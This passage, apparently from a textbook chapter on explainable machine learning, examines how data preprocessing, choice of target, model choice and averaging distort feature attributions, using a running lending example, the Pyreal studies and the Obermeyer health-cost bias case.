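Ethicists, who check whether a system is fair, may need the model's own features or the readable ones, depending on what they are checking. Some properties of features depend on others. For example, a reader can recalculate a feature only if she can find the raw data.

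The most useful part of the list is the distinction between model-ready and interpretable features. The lender can give its model −0.58 and the applicant $25,040, since neither number suits both.

Zytek and colleagues worked mostly with decision makers, so their list is less certain to apply to people who receive decisions, like the applicant. They also left out properties that depend on what a feature means, such as whether a person can change it. A refused applicant may care about that more than anything in the table, because she can pay off a loan but can't change her age.

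### Translating features back for display

The remedy is to undo the preprocessing when showing an explanation. The lender would have to keep whatever the reversal requires.

| What the model receives | What the applicant could see | What the lender has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| `inc_std` = −0.58 | Income: $25,040 a year | The average and standard deviation |
| `occ_driver` = 1, `occ_nurse` = 0, `occ_teacher` = 0 | Occupation: driver | A list of the columns that replaced occupation |
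| `debt_sqrt` = 70 | Other debts: $4,900 | The formula (a square root) |
| `addr_years` = 4 | Years at this address: 4 (you left this blank, so we used the median) | A flag on each filled-in value |
| `bal_mean` = 310 | Average balance: $310, with a link to the monthly balances | The link between the average and the balances |

A lender has to flag a missing value when it fills it in, because afterwards a made-up 4 looks exactly like a real one. Linking an average balance to the twelve monthly balances behind it matters if an applicant suspects an error, since she can check the monthly balances against her bank statements but can't check the average on its own.

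Some translations add information that neither the raw data nor the model contained. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, equal-width grouping puts a forest plot at 2,157 metres in the range from 1,859 to 2,525 metres, while an ecologist would call it foothills. Child welfare screeners relied on developmental age groups, such as infant, toddler and teenager. Developers can also add up related counts, such as referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse, so screeners have fewer numbers to read.

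Combining features can also hide what a model does, as Zytek and colleagues warn. In their example, a developer includes race in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", which hides the fact that the model raises a person's predicted risk of reoffending because they are black. Adding the lender's attributions together can have the same effect. If an applicant's age adds 0.3 to her score and her savings subtract 0.3, a combined entry called "personal circumstances" shows zero, so she can't see that her age counted against her.

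### Pyreal and its user studies

Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, built software that does this translation automatically for data in tables. It distinguishes four forms of the data: the original form, the form the model needs, the form the explanation algorithm needs and the form the reader needs. An explanation of one prediction goes through five steps:

1. Pyreal converts the original data into the form that the explanation algorithm needs.
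2. The algorithm runs, and Pyreal converts the data further whenever the algorithm has to consult the model.
3. Pyreal undoes the conversions that made the explanation harder to read.
4. It applies any extra conversions that make the explanation easier to read.
5. It converts the case's own values into the same readable form and displays them next to the explanation.

The explanation algorithm and the model need the data in separate forms because some explanation algorithms shuffle values. If the model has one column per neighbourhood, shuffling each column separately can produce a house in two neighbourhoods, or in none. The algorithm can avoid this by shuffling a single neighbourhood column, which Pyreal then splits into the columns the model uses.

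Translating an attribution also requires a rule for the shares. Undoing standardisation changes the displayed value from −0.58 to $25,040 and leaves the share at +0.29. For one-hot columns, Pyreal adds the shares together. If `occ_driver` has a share of +0.10, `occ_nurse` −0.02 and `occ_teacher` +0.01, the applicant sees "Occupation: driver, +0.09". A feature that the model never received gets a share of zero. Some steps cannot be reversed. For instance, if the model received only a total, nobody can divide its share among the parts. In such cases, Pyreal stops translating or skips the step. Similar past cases and counterfactuals are easier to translate because each is a row of data that Pyreal can convert like any other.

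Even with the software, developers have to supply the plain descriptions and decide which conversions help their readers, so they still need to find out what those readers understand.

To test the result, Zytek and colleagues recruited 94 people online and showed them SHAP explanations of two models, one predicting California house prices and one predicting whether students pass a course. Each participant saw ten explanations, translated for one model and model-ready for the other, and rated the usefulness of each from 1 to 5.

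| Participants | Translated | Model-ready |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience with data, no work in real estate (28 people) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More experience with data, no work in real estate (36 people) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Work in real estate (30 people; house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

Translation helped its intended audience, people with little data experience and no work in real estate. They rated 40% of the translated explanations very or extremely useful, compared with 20% of the model-ready ones, though their average rating for the translated versions was only about the middle of the scale. People with more data experience preferred the model-ready versions, and for real-estate workers the difference was small. Some real-estate workers misread the translated versions because they were used to thinking about single homes, while each row in the data described a block of houses.

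Of the 23 participants with little data experience who said what made a model-ready explanation less useful, 21 had difficulty with the features or their standardised values. A real-estate worker asked "what does -0.62 mean for bedrooms?". Participants criticised the model itself in seven comments on translated explanations, compared with one on model-ready explanations. For example, one participant thought median income had too much influence on the predicted price. People have to understand an explanation at least partly to make that kind of objection, so the comments are better evidence than the ratings.

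The study measured perceived usefulness without asking participants to predict the model's behaviour or use the model to make a decision. The translated versions also combined new names, ordinary units and neighbourhoods instead of coordinates, so the ratings don't show which change mattered.

In a second study, 20 new participants saw both versions of each explanation side by side. The 12 with little data experience chose the translated version in 110 of 120 pairs (92%). The other eight chose it in 61 of 80 (76%), although people with more data experience had given it the lower ratings in the first study. Perhaps they found standardised values adequate until they saw the alternative. With eight people making ten choices each, a few individuals could also account for much of the result.

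### What a translation can lose

Zytek and colleagues have not formally verified that Pyreal's translated explanations still describe the model accurately (their fidelity), and leave this to future work. The risk of inaccuracy depends on the conversion. Undoing standardisation is safe because −0.58 and $25,040 are the same value on different scales. The model returns the same score for each coalition in the Shapley formula on either scale, so the feature's share cannot change.

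Replacing coordinates with a neighbourhood loses information. In Zytek and colleagues' housing example, the neighbourhood's share of the prediction is the sum of the shares for latitude and longitude. Two blocks in the same neighbourhood can have different shares, and the reader can't see why. One participant complained that the neighbourhood was not an accurate location, a fair criticism if the model uses exact coordinates.

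Adding up the Shapley values of one-hot columns is a less visible problem. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021), Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün showed that the sum is generally not the Shapley value of the original feature, because splitting a feature into columns changes the number of players in the game. They compared the sums with the correct values for 5,000 people, using a model of census data with four features split this way. The order of importance changed in 10% of cases, and they note that this figure would differ with other data. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls the practice "generally not justified and false".

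*Graphlet-based Decentralized Finance Transaction Method Classification* (2026) continues the practice. It adds up SHAP values over groups of related features to keep its explanations short, and notes that the sums and the baseline still add up to the model's prediction. That is true of any grouping, so it doesn't show that each group has the right share. A sum is harmless if it is labeled as a sum, but an applicant who reads "Occupation: driver, +0.09" will take it as the effect of her occupation.

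Amoukou and colleagues correct the error by treating all the columns from one feature as a single player, so that they are included or left out together. Pyreal could do the same because it allows a separate form of the data for the explanation algorithm. The algorithm would treat occupation as one feature, and the software would encode it only when running the model. By default, however, Pyreal gives the algorithm the same columns as the model.

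## How preprocessing changes an explanation, and how to record what it did

Preparing the data can change each feature's share of an attribution as well as its name and units, so an applicant who can read every feature may still be misled by the numbers. Standardising an income doesn't change its share, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* proves the same for any smooth, reversible recoding, such as taking the logarithm, if someone rewrites the model to make the same predictions from the recoded data. But a lender that fits a new model to the recoded data will generally get a different model, and its explanations can differ too.

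There is no such guarantee for steps that merge values, split a feature into several columns or fill in a blank.

### Grouping values together

Suppose another lender has four applicants, aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. It scores them with a linear model in which a higher score favours approval and each year of age adds 0.02. With the average applicant as the baseline, a feature's attribution in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average. The average age is 40, so the 30-year-old's attribution for age is

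$$0.02 \times (30 - 40) = -0.2$$

An analyst now puts everyone under 50 into one group and replaces their ages with the group's median, which is 40. The ages become 40, 40, 50 and 40, with an average of 42.5, and the attribution becomes

$$0.02 \times (40 - 42.5) = -0.05$$

Three quarters of the effect has disappeared, although the model still has the same weight. Age's contribution to the applicant's score has risen by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.8, while the baseline's score has risen by 0.05, so the attribution changes by the difference, 0.15. If the analyst groups only her age and keeps the original four people as the baseline, her attribution is exactly zero.

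Whether the attribution of −0.05 is correct depends on which age the model received. If the lender groups ages before scoring anyone, the model treated her as a 40-year-old, and the small attribution is correct. If the model received her true age and only the explanation software received the grouped one, the explanation describes a slightly different person. For example, if the cut-off is 1 and she scores 0.85, she is refused a loan that she would have got at 40, with a score of 1.05. Her age made the difference, yet the explanation attributes almost nothing to it.

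*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of 2018 Virginia census data to test the effect of grouping.

| Dataset | People | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 46,144 | 8, of which 5 are categories | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 |
| ACS Public Coverage | 25,524 | 16, of which 13 are categories | Whether a person has public health insurance |

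The paper used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In one example from the income data, it kept the classifier fixed and divided ages into 12 equal-width ranges, representing each range by its median age. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. Its weight after grouping was 0.37, but the size of the drop is less clear because the paper gives the original weight as 0.99 in one place and −0.59 in another.

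Hwang and colleagues merged four race categories (White, Black, Asian and other) in various ways, such as White against everyone else, or White and Black against Asian and other. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. They suspect that being White was a strong signal on its own and that the merger diluted it. They describe the classifier as fixed in this experiment too, so the model still used race as before.

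One way to catch such a mismatch is to add up the shares and check whether the total still gives the model's original decision. In the race experiments, at least 98% of explanations passed this test. On the income data, 88.6% passed with ages in two groups and 94.6% with ages in seven. But the test only catches errors that change the decision. If an applicant's score moves from 0.7 to 0.9, her explanation passes because both scores are below the cut-off of 1, even though it has lost most of the effect of her age.

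Hwang and colleagues also trained new models on data with age grouped into ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. The rank of age moved by as many as 20 places for some people, and it often fell by three to five places where age had been the top feature. The income data have only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts the columns of an encoded category separately. Age generally became more important as the number of groups grew. These results are less worrying than those with a fixed model. A model that receives only broad age ranges has less information about age to use, so its lower attributions for age may be accurate.

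Hwang and colleagues tested one explanation method and one type of model, on data from one state, and looked at age and race separately. Their experiments show that ordinary grouping can change an attribution a great deal, but not how often this happens in real systems. Anyone who controls the grouping can also choose groups that make a protected feature look unimportant. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. In the age example, an auditor would need to know the boundaries of the groups, the value that replaced each group, and whether the model or only the explanation software received the replacements.

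### Splitting one category into several columns

Grouping merges values, while encoding often turns one feature into several columns. Adding up those columns' Shapley values generally gives the wrong value for the feature.

A lender operates in four regions and records them in two columns of zeros and ones, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its model multiplies three inputs:

$$f = v \times r_1 \times r_2$$

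Here $v$ is 1 if the lender has verified the applicant's income, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two region columns. The applicant has a verified income and lives in region 11, so her score is 1. The baseline is an applicant in region 00 whose income is unverified, and its score is 0.

Suppose the algorithm changes the three inputs one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's. The score stays at 0 until the last input changes, so all the credit goes to whichever input comes last. Each input comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets ⅓. Summing the shares of the two region columns gives the region ⅔.

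If the algorithm treats the region as one input, there are only two inputs, the region and the verified income. Each comes last in half of the orders, so each gets ½. The formula for a group of columns in *Accurate Shapley Values* gives the same result. It averages what the region adds when it joins an unverified income (0) and a verified one (1):

$$\frac{1}{2}\,(0 + 1) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The income's share also changes, from ⅓ to ½, although the income column is unchanged. With 32 regions in five columns and a model that multiplies all five by $v$, adding up the columns would give the region ⅚ and the income ⅙. The region would appear more important because the lender needed a longer code.

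The two answers differ because separate columns bring other regions into the comparison. When $r_1$ has changed and $r_2$ hasn't, the model scores someone in region 10, where neither the applicant nor the baseline lives. With one-hot columns the record can be impossible, like the house in two neighbourhoods. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a model wasn't trained on such combinations, so its predictions for them are unreliable, and so are explanations based on those predictions.

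The sum is correct if the model just adds up its columns and the baseline is a single case. Each column's contribution then doesn't depend on the others, so adding the shares gives the same number as grouping the columns. But few people would need a post-hoc explanation for a model that simple.

Amoukou and colleagues compared summed shares with the correct values for an artificial model with three numerical features and one category. In the case they display, the sign of some shares depended on how they had encoded the category, and it was often the opposite of the correct one. In a census model, education looked important when they added up the shares of its columns and unimportant when they treated the columns as one feature. So the algorithm has to be given the list of columns that belong together before it calculates the shares, because merging the columns afterwards for display does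 not correct the result.

### Filling in missing values

The way a pipeline fills in missing values can change both the score and its explanation. *Jenga* (2021), which presents a framework for studying how data errors affect predictions, mentions a real linear model that had to make predictions for people whose ages were missing. In the earlier model, the weight for age is 0.02 and the average age is 40. If the software replaces a missing age with 0, the attribution for age is −0.8, the lowest that any age could produce. If it uses the average instead, the attribution is 0.

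Zero looks like the better answer, but an applicant could easily misread it to mean that her age made no difference, when the lender didn't know her age. An applicant who really is 40 also gets zero. Flagging the filled-in value would distinguish the two cases.

The choice also affects people who left nothing blank. *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle* (Stoyanovich, 2024), a course reader, describes a job application form with an optional question on gender. Half of the applicants are men and half are women, but women skip the question more often. A common setting in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, fills each blank with the most frequent answer, which here is "male".

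Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 500 women and 40 of 500 men skip the question. After the missing answers are filled in, the table lists 300 women and 700 men. Suppose also that a linear model subtracts 0.4 from a woman's score.

| Applicant | Attribution for gender with complete answers | After filling blanks with "male" |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who answered | −0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.20 | −0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = −0.28 |
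| A woman who skipped the question | −0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.20 | −0.4 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.12 |

The explanation now shows gender as an advantage for the woman who skipped the question. This correctly describes her score, because the model received "male" and subtracted nothing, but it badly misrepresents how the employer treats women. An auditor who averaged the attributions of everyone recorded as a woman would also miss the 200 women who skipped the question.

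More sophisticated imputation (filling in missing values) doesn't remove the problem. Stoyanovich's reader gives the example of a form that offers only "male" and "female". Any method that picks an existing value will assign one of them to a non-binary applicant who left the question blank. Methods that predict a missing category often consider only the most frequent categories, so they never assign anyone to a small group.

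Some blanks shouldn't be filled. In the household surveys behind Carrillo and colleagues' poverty model, for example, minors skip the questions about work. An analyst who replaced those blanks with the most common answer could record a seven-year-old as having a job, and an attribution shown to her family might then list that job as raising their estimated income.

These examples show how imputation can distort an attribution, but not how large the distortion usually is. The size depends on who leaves blanks and why, and the table no longer shows either once the blanks are filled in.

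### Recording what each operation did

One way to explain preprocessing is to record every operation and its effect on the rows. Such a record is a form of provenance, which covers where data came from, who did what to them, and when. Analysts rarely have time to write this record by hand, so several researchers have tried to generate it from the code that prepares the data.

Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, describe a Python library called mlinspect that does this without asking analysts to change their scripts. It works roughly as follows:

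1. It runs the script once and builds a graph of the operations, with arrows showing where each one's output goes next. A typical graph contains joins (which match rows from two tables), filters, imputation steps and encoders.
2. It attaches notes to the rows, such as an identifier for each row's source, and carries them from one operation to the next.
3. After each operation, it compares the rows that went in with the rows that came out. It can count how many belong to each age group or race, for instance.
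4. It stores the counts with that operation in the graph, so an analyst can see where the proportions changed.

In one example, a model predicts which patients are at high risk of serious complications. The script joins patients' personal details to their medical histories, drops the age group column, keeps only patients from certain counties and fills in missing values for race with the most common one. Any step that removes rows could change the mix of ages, even if it doesn't use age. This is hard to notice once the column is gone, but the notes attached to the rows still record each patient's age group.

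The same check would be useful for the lender's 40,000 loans, 400 of which went to borrowers under 21. Suppose the analyst joins the loans to credit bureau records and drops every loan without a match. Young borrowers are less likely to have a record. The figures after the first row are invented.

| Operation | Loans left | Borrowers under 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the loan file | 40,000 | 400 | 1.00% |
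| Join to bureau records | 36,000 | 90 | 0.25% |
| Keep branches that are still open | 32,000 | 84 | 0.26% |
| Fill missing incomes with the median | 32,000 | 84 | 0.26% |

The lender's datasheet would correctly report that 1% of the loans went to borrowers under 21, but the model would be trained on only 84 of those loans. A 20-year-old applicant who relied on the datasheet would overestimate how much the model had learned from people her age. Because the datasheet describes the data as collected, she would need the record of operations to see which loans were used in training.

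A change in proportions can be justified. A lender building a model for personal loans has a good reason to remove business loans from the data, even though this will probably change the mix of ages. The check finds the operation that changed the proportions, but a person still has to judge whether it was appropriate.

It can also miss gradual changes. Grafberger (2024) acknowledges in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* that mlinspect examines operations one at a time. If five filters each cut a group's share by a tenth, the group would keep 59% of its original share, but a check that allows changes of up to 20% per operation would pass all five. Comparing the final table with the original would reveal the total loss.

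The library is also limited to scripts that use standard operations from popular libraries, so it may be unable to interpret a loop that an analyst writes herself to clean the data. Grafberger and colleagues cite an analysis of several million notebooks, which found that more than half use pandas, the most common Python library for tables, and over a quarter use scikit-learn. To save time, mlinspect keeps only one possible source when an operation merges duplicate rows, so its record of where a row came from can be incomplete.

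Counts show only how an operation changed the rows. An analyst can find out how it affected the model by changing the operation and rerunning the whole pipeline. A later library by Grafberger and others, mlwhatif, automates this. It can be used to test what would have happened if the script had cleaned the data differently, if some values had been missing, or if the model had lacked a certain feature. The library generates the altered versions, runs them together and reuses any work they share. Grafberger describes comparing their accuracy or fairness. A lender could apply the same idea to a single applicant by comparing her score and attributions with and without the median incomes, though each altered version would also produce a new model.

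### Tracing importance back to the source rows

A record of operations also helps us estimate which of the original rows helped or harmed the model. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values for this, treating rows of data, rather than features, as the players. A coalition is a set of source rows, and its value is the quality of a model trained on those rows alone, measured by accuracy or fairness on separate test cases. This is a form of training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example shaped a model's behaviour.

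Earlier methods of this kind began with the finished table of model-ready features. That hides a common type of error. Say that two loans come from the same branch, and the analyst has joined each of them to a single row describing that branch. If $l_1$, $l_2$ and $b$ equal 1 when the source rows for the two loans and the branch are present, and 0 when they are absent, the finished training rows exist only when these products equal 1:

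$$t_1 = l_1 \times b \qquad t_2 = l_2 \times b$$

Suppose each finished row raises the model's accuracy by one percentage point. The credit for each product splits equally between its two players, as with the region and the verified income. The two loans get half a point each, and the branch gets half a point from each product, or one point in total. An analysis of the finished table would give each training row one point and wouldn't show that both rows depended on the same branch record. If that record contained an error, the analyst would have to find it separately in each row.

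Exact calculation is even less practical for rows than for features, because a data set usually has far more rows. Even methods that sample the coalitions have to train the model many times, and Karlaš and colleagues report that a data set of only 1,000 examples could take an hour. Their system, DataScope, uses two approximations to avoid this.

The system replaces the lender's model with a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common outcome among the few training rows most similar to a new case. This classifier's structure lets the system count coalitions that have the same effect instead of listing them all. The system also calculates averages and similar statistics once, from the complete data, and keeps them fixed. Otherwise, removing one loan would change the average income and therefore the standardised income in every other row.

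Treating the average as fixed causes little error in a large dataset. If the average income of 40,000 borrowers is $32,000, removing someone who earns $100,000 lowers it by about $1.70. With the four applicants in the age example, removing the 50-year-old would lower the average age from 40 to 36.7, so treating it as fixed would be a poor approximation.

Karlaš and colleagues examined 500,000 real pipelines from Microsoft and found that DataScope could handle a large majority, either directly or after holding such statistics constant. They report that it was up to 10,000 times faster than sampling and at least as good at finding problems in data. They expect the nearest-neighbour substitute to fail when a model depends on properties of the whole population, such as the balance between groups, and suggest returning to sampling then.

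The lender would mainly use the values to decide which records to check. The phone deferrals that its software logged as missed payments might stand out as rows that lower the model's accuracy. The values wouldn't show what was wrong with those rows, so someone would still have to read the files to find out that the borrowers had permission to pay late.

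## Explaining modelling assumptions and individual predictions

After the analyst has corrected the phone deferrals and finished the table, the lender still has to choose what the model should predict, what kind of model to fit, how to count its errors, which score leads to a refusal and whose applications the model is for. Each choice can affect what happens to the applicant, but a feature attribution doesn't show any of them.

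The quantity a model learns to predict is called its target. Suppose one applicant wants to borrow $2,000 and has a 20% chance of default, while another wants $20,000 and has a 4% chance. A model that predicts default ranks the first applicant as riskier. But if the lender loses the whole sum in a default, its expected loss is $400 on the first loan and $800 on the second, so a model that predicts the money lost would rank the second applicant as riskier.

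The loss function is the formula that measures error during fitting. Suppose the lender predicts dollars lost, and ten past borrowers look identical in the table. Nine repaid in full and the tenth cost the lender $5,000. The best single prediction for all ten is their average, $500, if the loss function squares each error, but their median, zero, if it uses the absolute error. A new applicant with the same details would get one of these two predictions, depending on the loss function, and either could come with a perfectly accurate attribution.

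The decision threshold, the risk above which a lender refuses an applicant, often depends on business costs. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,500, the lender breaks even at a default risk of 10%. If a default costs only $2,000, it breaks even at 20%. The lender would refuse an applicant with a 15% risk in the first case and accept her in the second, even though the attribution for her prediction is the same in both.

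Attributions don't reveal when a model doesn't suit an applicant either. Software will calculate an attribution for anyone whose details fit the columns, even a business owner scored by a model meant only for personal loans, and the shares will still add up.

### What a model card records

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard form for such information in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a short document that accompanies a finished model, much as a datasheet accompanies a dataset. The following example, with invented entries, shows where the lender's choices would go.

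| Choice | The lender's entry | Place on the model card |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Default within 24 months | No prompt of its own; fits under model details or intended use |
| Model family | A combination of decision trees | Model type |
| Loss function | Squared error of the predicted probability | Information about training algorithms and parameters |
| Threshold | Refuse above a 10% risk | Decision thresholds |
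| Population | Adults who want a personal loan; not businesses | Intended uses and users; out-of-scope uses |

The card also covers the training and evaluation data, the groups and conditions that might affect performance, and ethical considerations. In its summary of the format, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also lists the differences between a model and its previous versions. This information would help an applicant whom the lender refused in March and accepted in May with the same details.

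An entry such as "refuse above 10%" explains little by itself. Under the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers give the rationale for each threshold, which here would be the break-even calculation, and their reasons for choosing their performance measures over others. The template has no separate prompt for the target, which is a more serious gap because the target can be the most consequential choice.

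### A health-care model that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

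The tool's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical costs in the following year, which the hospital used as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it didn't measure illness equally well.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
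|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care and worse relations with doctors contribute to this gap. They ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

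The study did not calculate feature attributions, but a simplified model shows why accurate ones would not have revealed the problem. Suppose the predicted cost is $1,500 plus 0.8 times last year's cost, and last year's average was $7,500. A patient who cost $5,000 gets an attribution of

$$0.8 \times (5{,}000 - 7{,}500) = -2{,}000$$

A Black patient with $5,000 in costs is on average sicker than a White patient with the same costs (Chicago Booth, *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*). If the first has four chronic conditions and the second has three, both still get −$2,000. That number correctly explains the predicted cost for both, but a nurse would be wrong to conclude from it that they need equally little care.

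Race has no share in the attribution because it is not a feature. The shares add up to the right score, and the score matches patients' later costs, so neither check would reveal a problem. A careful reader might question how much weight past spending gets, but spending and illness are highly correlated, which is why the target looked reasonable. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with health records, including diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results.

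Doctors saw background information about the patients but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health among them had been chosen.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice of target directly. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race as an input, and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

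| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group but had much less effect on how well the models found costly or ill patients. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same features and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the measured bias by 84%.

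A model card with the statement "this score predicts spending, and we use it to judge need" would have given readers a reason to ask whether the relationship between spending and need differs between groups, but they would still have needed the health records to find out.

### Models that agree on the prediction but not on the reasons

Even with a fixed target, a lender can usually find several models that perform about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as a group of models that are trained on the same data and perform about equally well.

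Suppose the lender charges a late fee for every missed payment, so the two columns in its table always match. Model A's score is the number of missed payments. Model B's score is half the number of missed payments plus half the number of late fees. An applicant with two of each scores 2 on both models. If the baseline is an applicant with no missed payments or late fees, her attributions are 2 for missed payments and 0 for late fees under model A, and 1 for each under model B.

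Both explanations are right, and no past loan could help the lender choose between the models, which would disagree only about someone whose number of fees differed from their number of missed payments. But the choice could matter to the applicant. If a manager cancels one of her fees, her score falls to 1.5 under model B but stays at 2 under model A.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured this kind of disagreement by fitting four tree-based models and a logistic regression to each of 24 real datasets and keeping the test cases on which all five gave the same prediction, 68.3% on average. Thackshanaramana then ranked the features by their SHAP values and compared the models in pairs by rank correlation, making 93,510 comparisons. A correlation of 1 means two models put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

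The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. One reason is that a feature's share doesn't depend on the other features in a linear model, but can in a tree-based model.

In a census dataset, the top features for predicting income were marital status, relationship and occupation in one tree-based model, and years of education, sex and age in the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana argues that an audit would flag sex only in the logistic regression. But the relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", which indicate sex, so an auditor who knew what the column contained could flag the tree-based model too.

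The 35.4% is best treated as a rough figure. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the models were not equally good, with average accuracies ranging from 0.792 to 0.827. Two models that both predict "default" may also give quite different probabilities. The experiment used an exact SHAP algorithm for the trees and a sampling one for the logistic regression, which could explain part of the gap between them. With LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 on the five datasets tested.

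Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the model family, partly because pairs of models from the same family agreed perfectly in a controlled test. For the trees, however, that test compared XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed. XGBoost's default settings use hardly any randomness, so the paired models were probably almost identical. Neural networks were far less consistent than trees in a separate comparison, where 34.4% of pairs of neural networks had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 10.0% of pairs of tree-based models.

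*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise found that near-optimal models that differed only in their random starting values often had markedly different attributions. Accepting less accurate models barely changed how much the attributions agreed, particularly on image data. So a lender probably can't avoid the problem by considering only the most accurate models.

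The applicant wants to know why the lender's chosen model refused her, and the attribution for that model can still be correct when attributions for other models differ. But the disagreement undermines the stronger conclusion that the data identify missed payments as the reason she is risky. The lender should therefore also be able to explain why it chose this model. The prompts on a model card cover the model's type but not the alternatives the developer rejected.

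Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between all the candidate models for each case. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. The paper suggests that lenders and others treat no single explanation as definitive when the average is that low. In one of its examples, a case with a low score goes to human review and the explanation is withheld. Human review seems sensible, but the applicant would still deserve the explanation, with a warning that other reasonable models gave different reasons.

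### Average curves and individual curves

To explain how a model behaves in general, an analyst can vary one feature and watch the score, and there are two ways to plot the result. An individual conditional expectation curve takes a single case, changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. A partial dependence curve is the average of these curves over many cases. If $x_i$ stands for the other features of case $i$, and $v$ is the value given to the feature under study, the two are

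$$\text{ICE}_i(v) = f(v, x_i) \qquad \text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_i)$$

The toy model from the first section adds up a borrower's missed payments and other loans but does not count the first one. Here are its scores for three borrowers as the number of other loans changes. The middle columns are individual curves, and the last is the partial dependence curve.

| Other loans | No missed payments | One missed payment | Two missed payments | Average |
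|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.00 |

The first loan adds nothing to the score of the borrower with a clean record and 1 to the score of each of the other two. The average effect is 0.67, which is not correct for any of the three. The applicant has two missed payments and one existing loan, so she scores 2. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.2, she could get the new loan by paying off the existing one, which would lower her score to 1. Someone who subtracted the average effect instead would calculate 1.33 and wrongly tell her that paying it off would not be enough.

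Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. If another loan raises the score of half the borrowers by 1 and lowers the score of the other half by 1, the partial dependence curve is flat.

The average curve is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how the lender generally treats people with several loans. Sokol and Flach describe this trade-off using two terms from Kulesza and colleagues, completeness and soundness. A complete explanation carries over to other cases, but it tends to be too broad to inform anyone unless it is also sound, meaning accurate about the case at hand. A sound explanation that isn't complete can be too specific.

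Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, count individual curves as truthful to the model even though separate software draws them, because every point is one of the model's own predictions. A simplified copy of the model, by contrast, can behave differently from the original. But truthful curves can still mislead someone who forgets how the software made them. Like the coalitions in a Shapley calculation, they can include impossible cases. They also assume that nothing else changes, but if the applicant used her savings to pay off the loan, her savings would fall too.

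### Choosing what to explain and whom to compare

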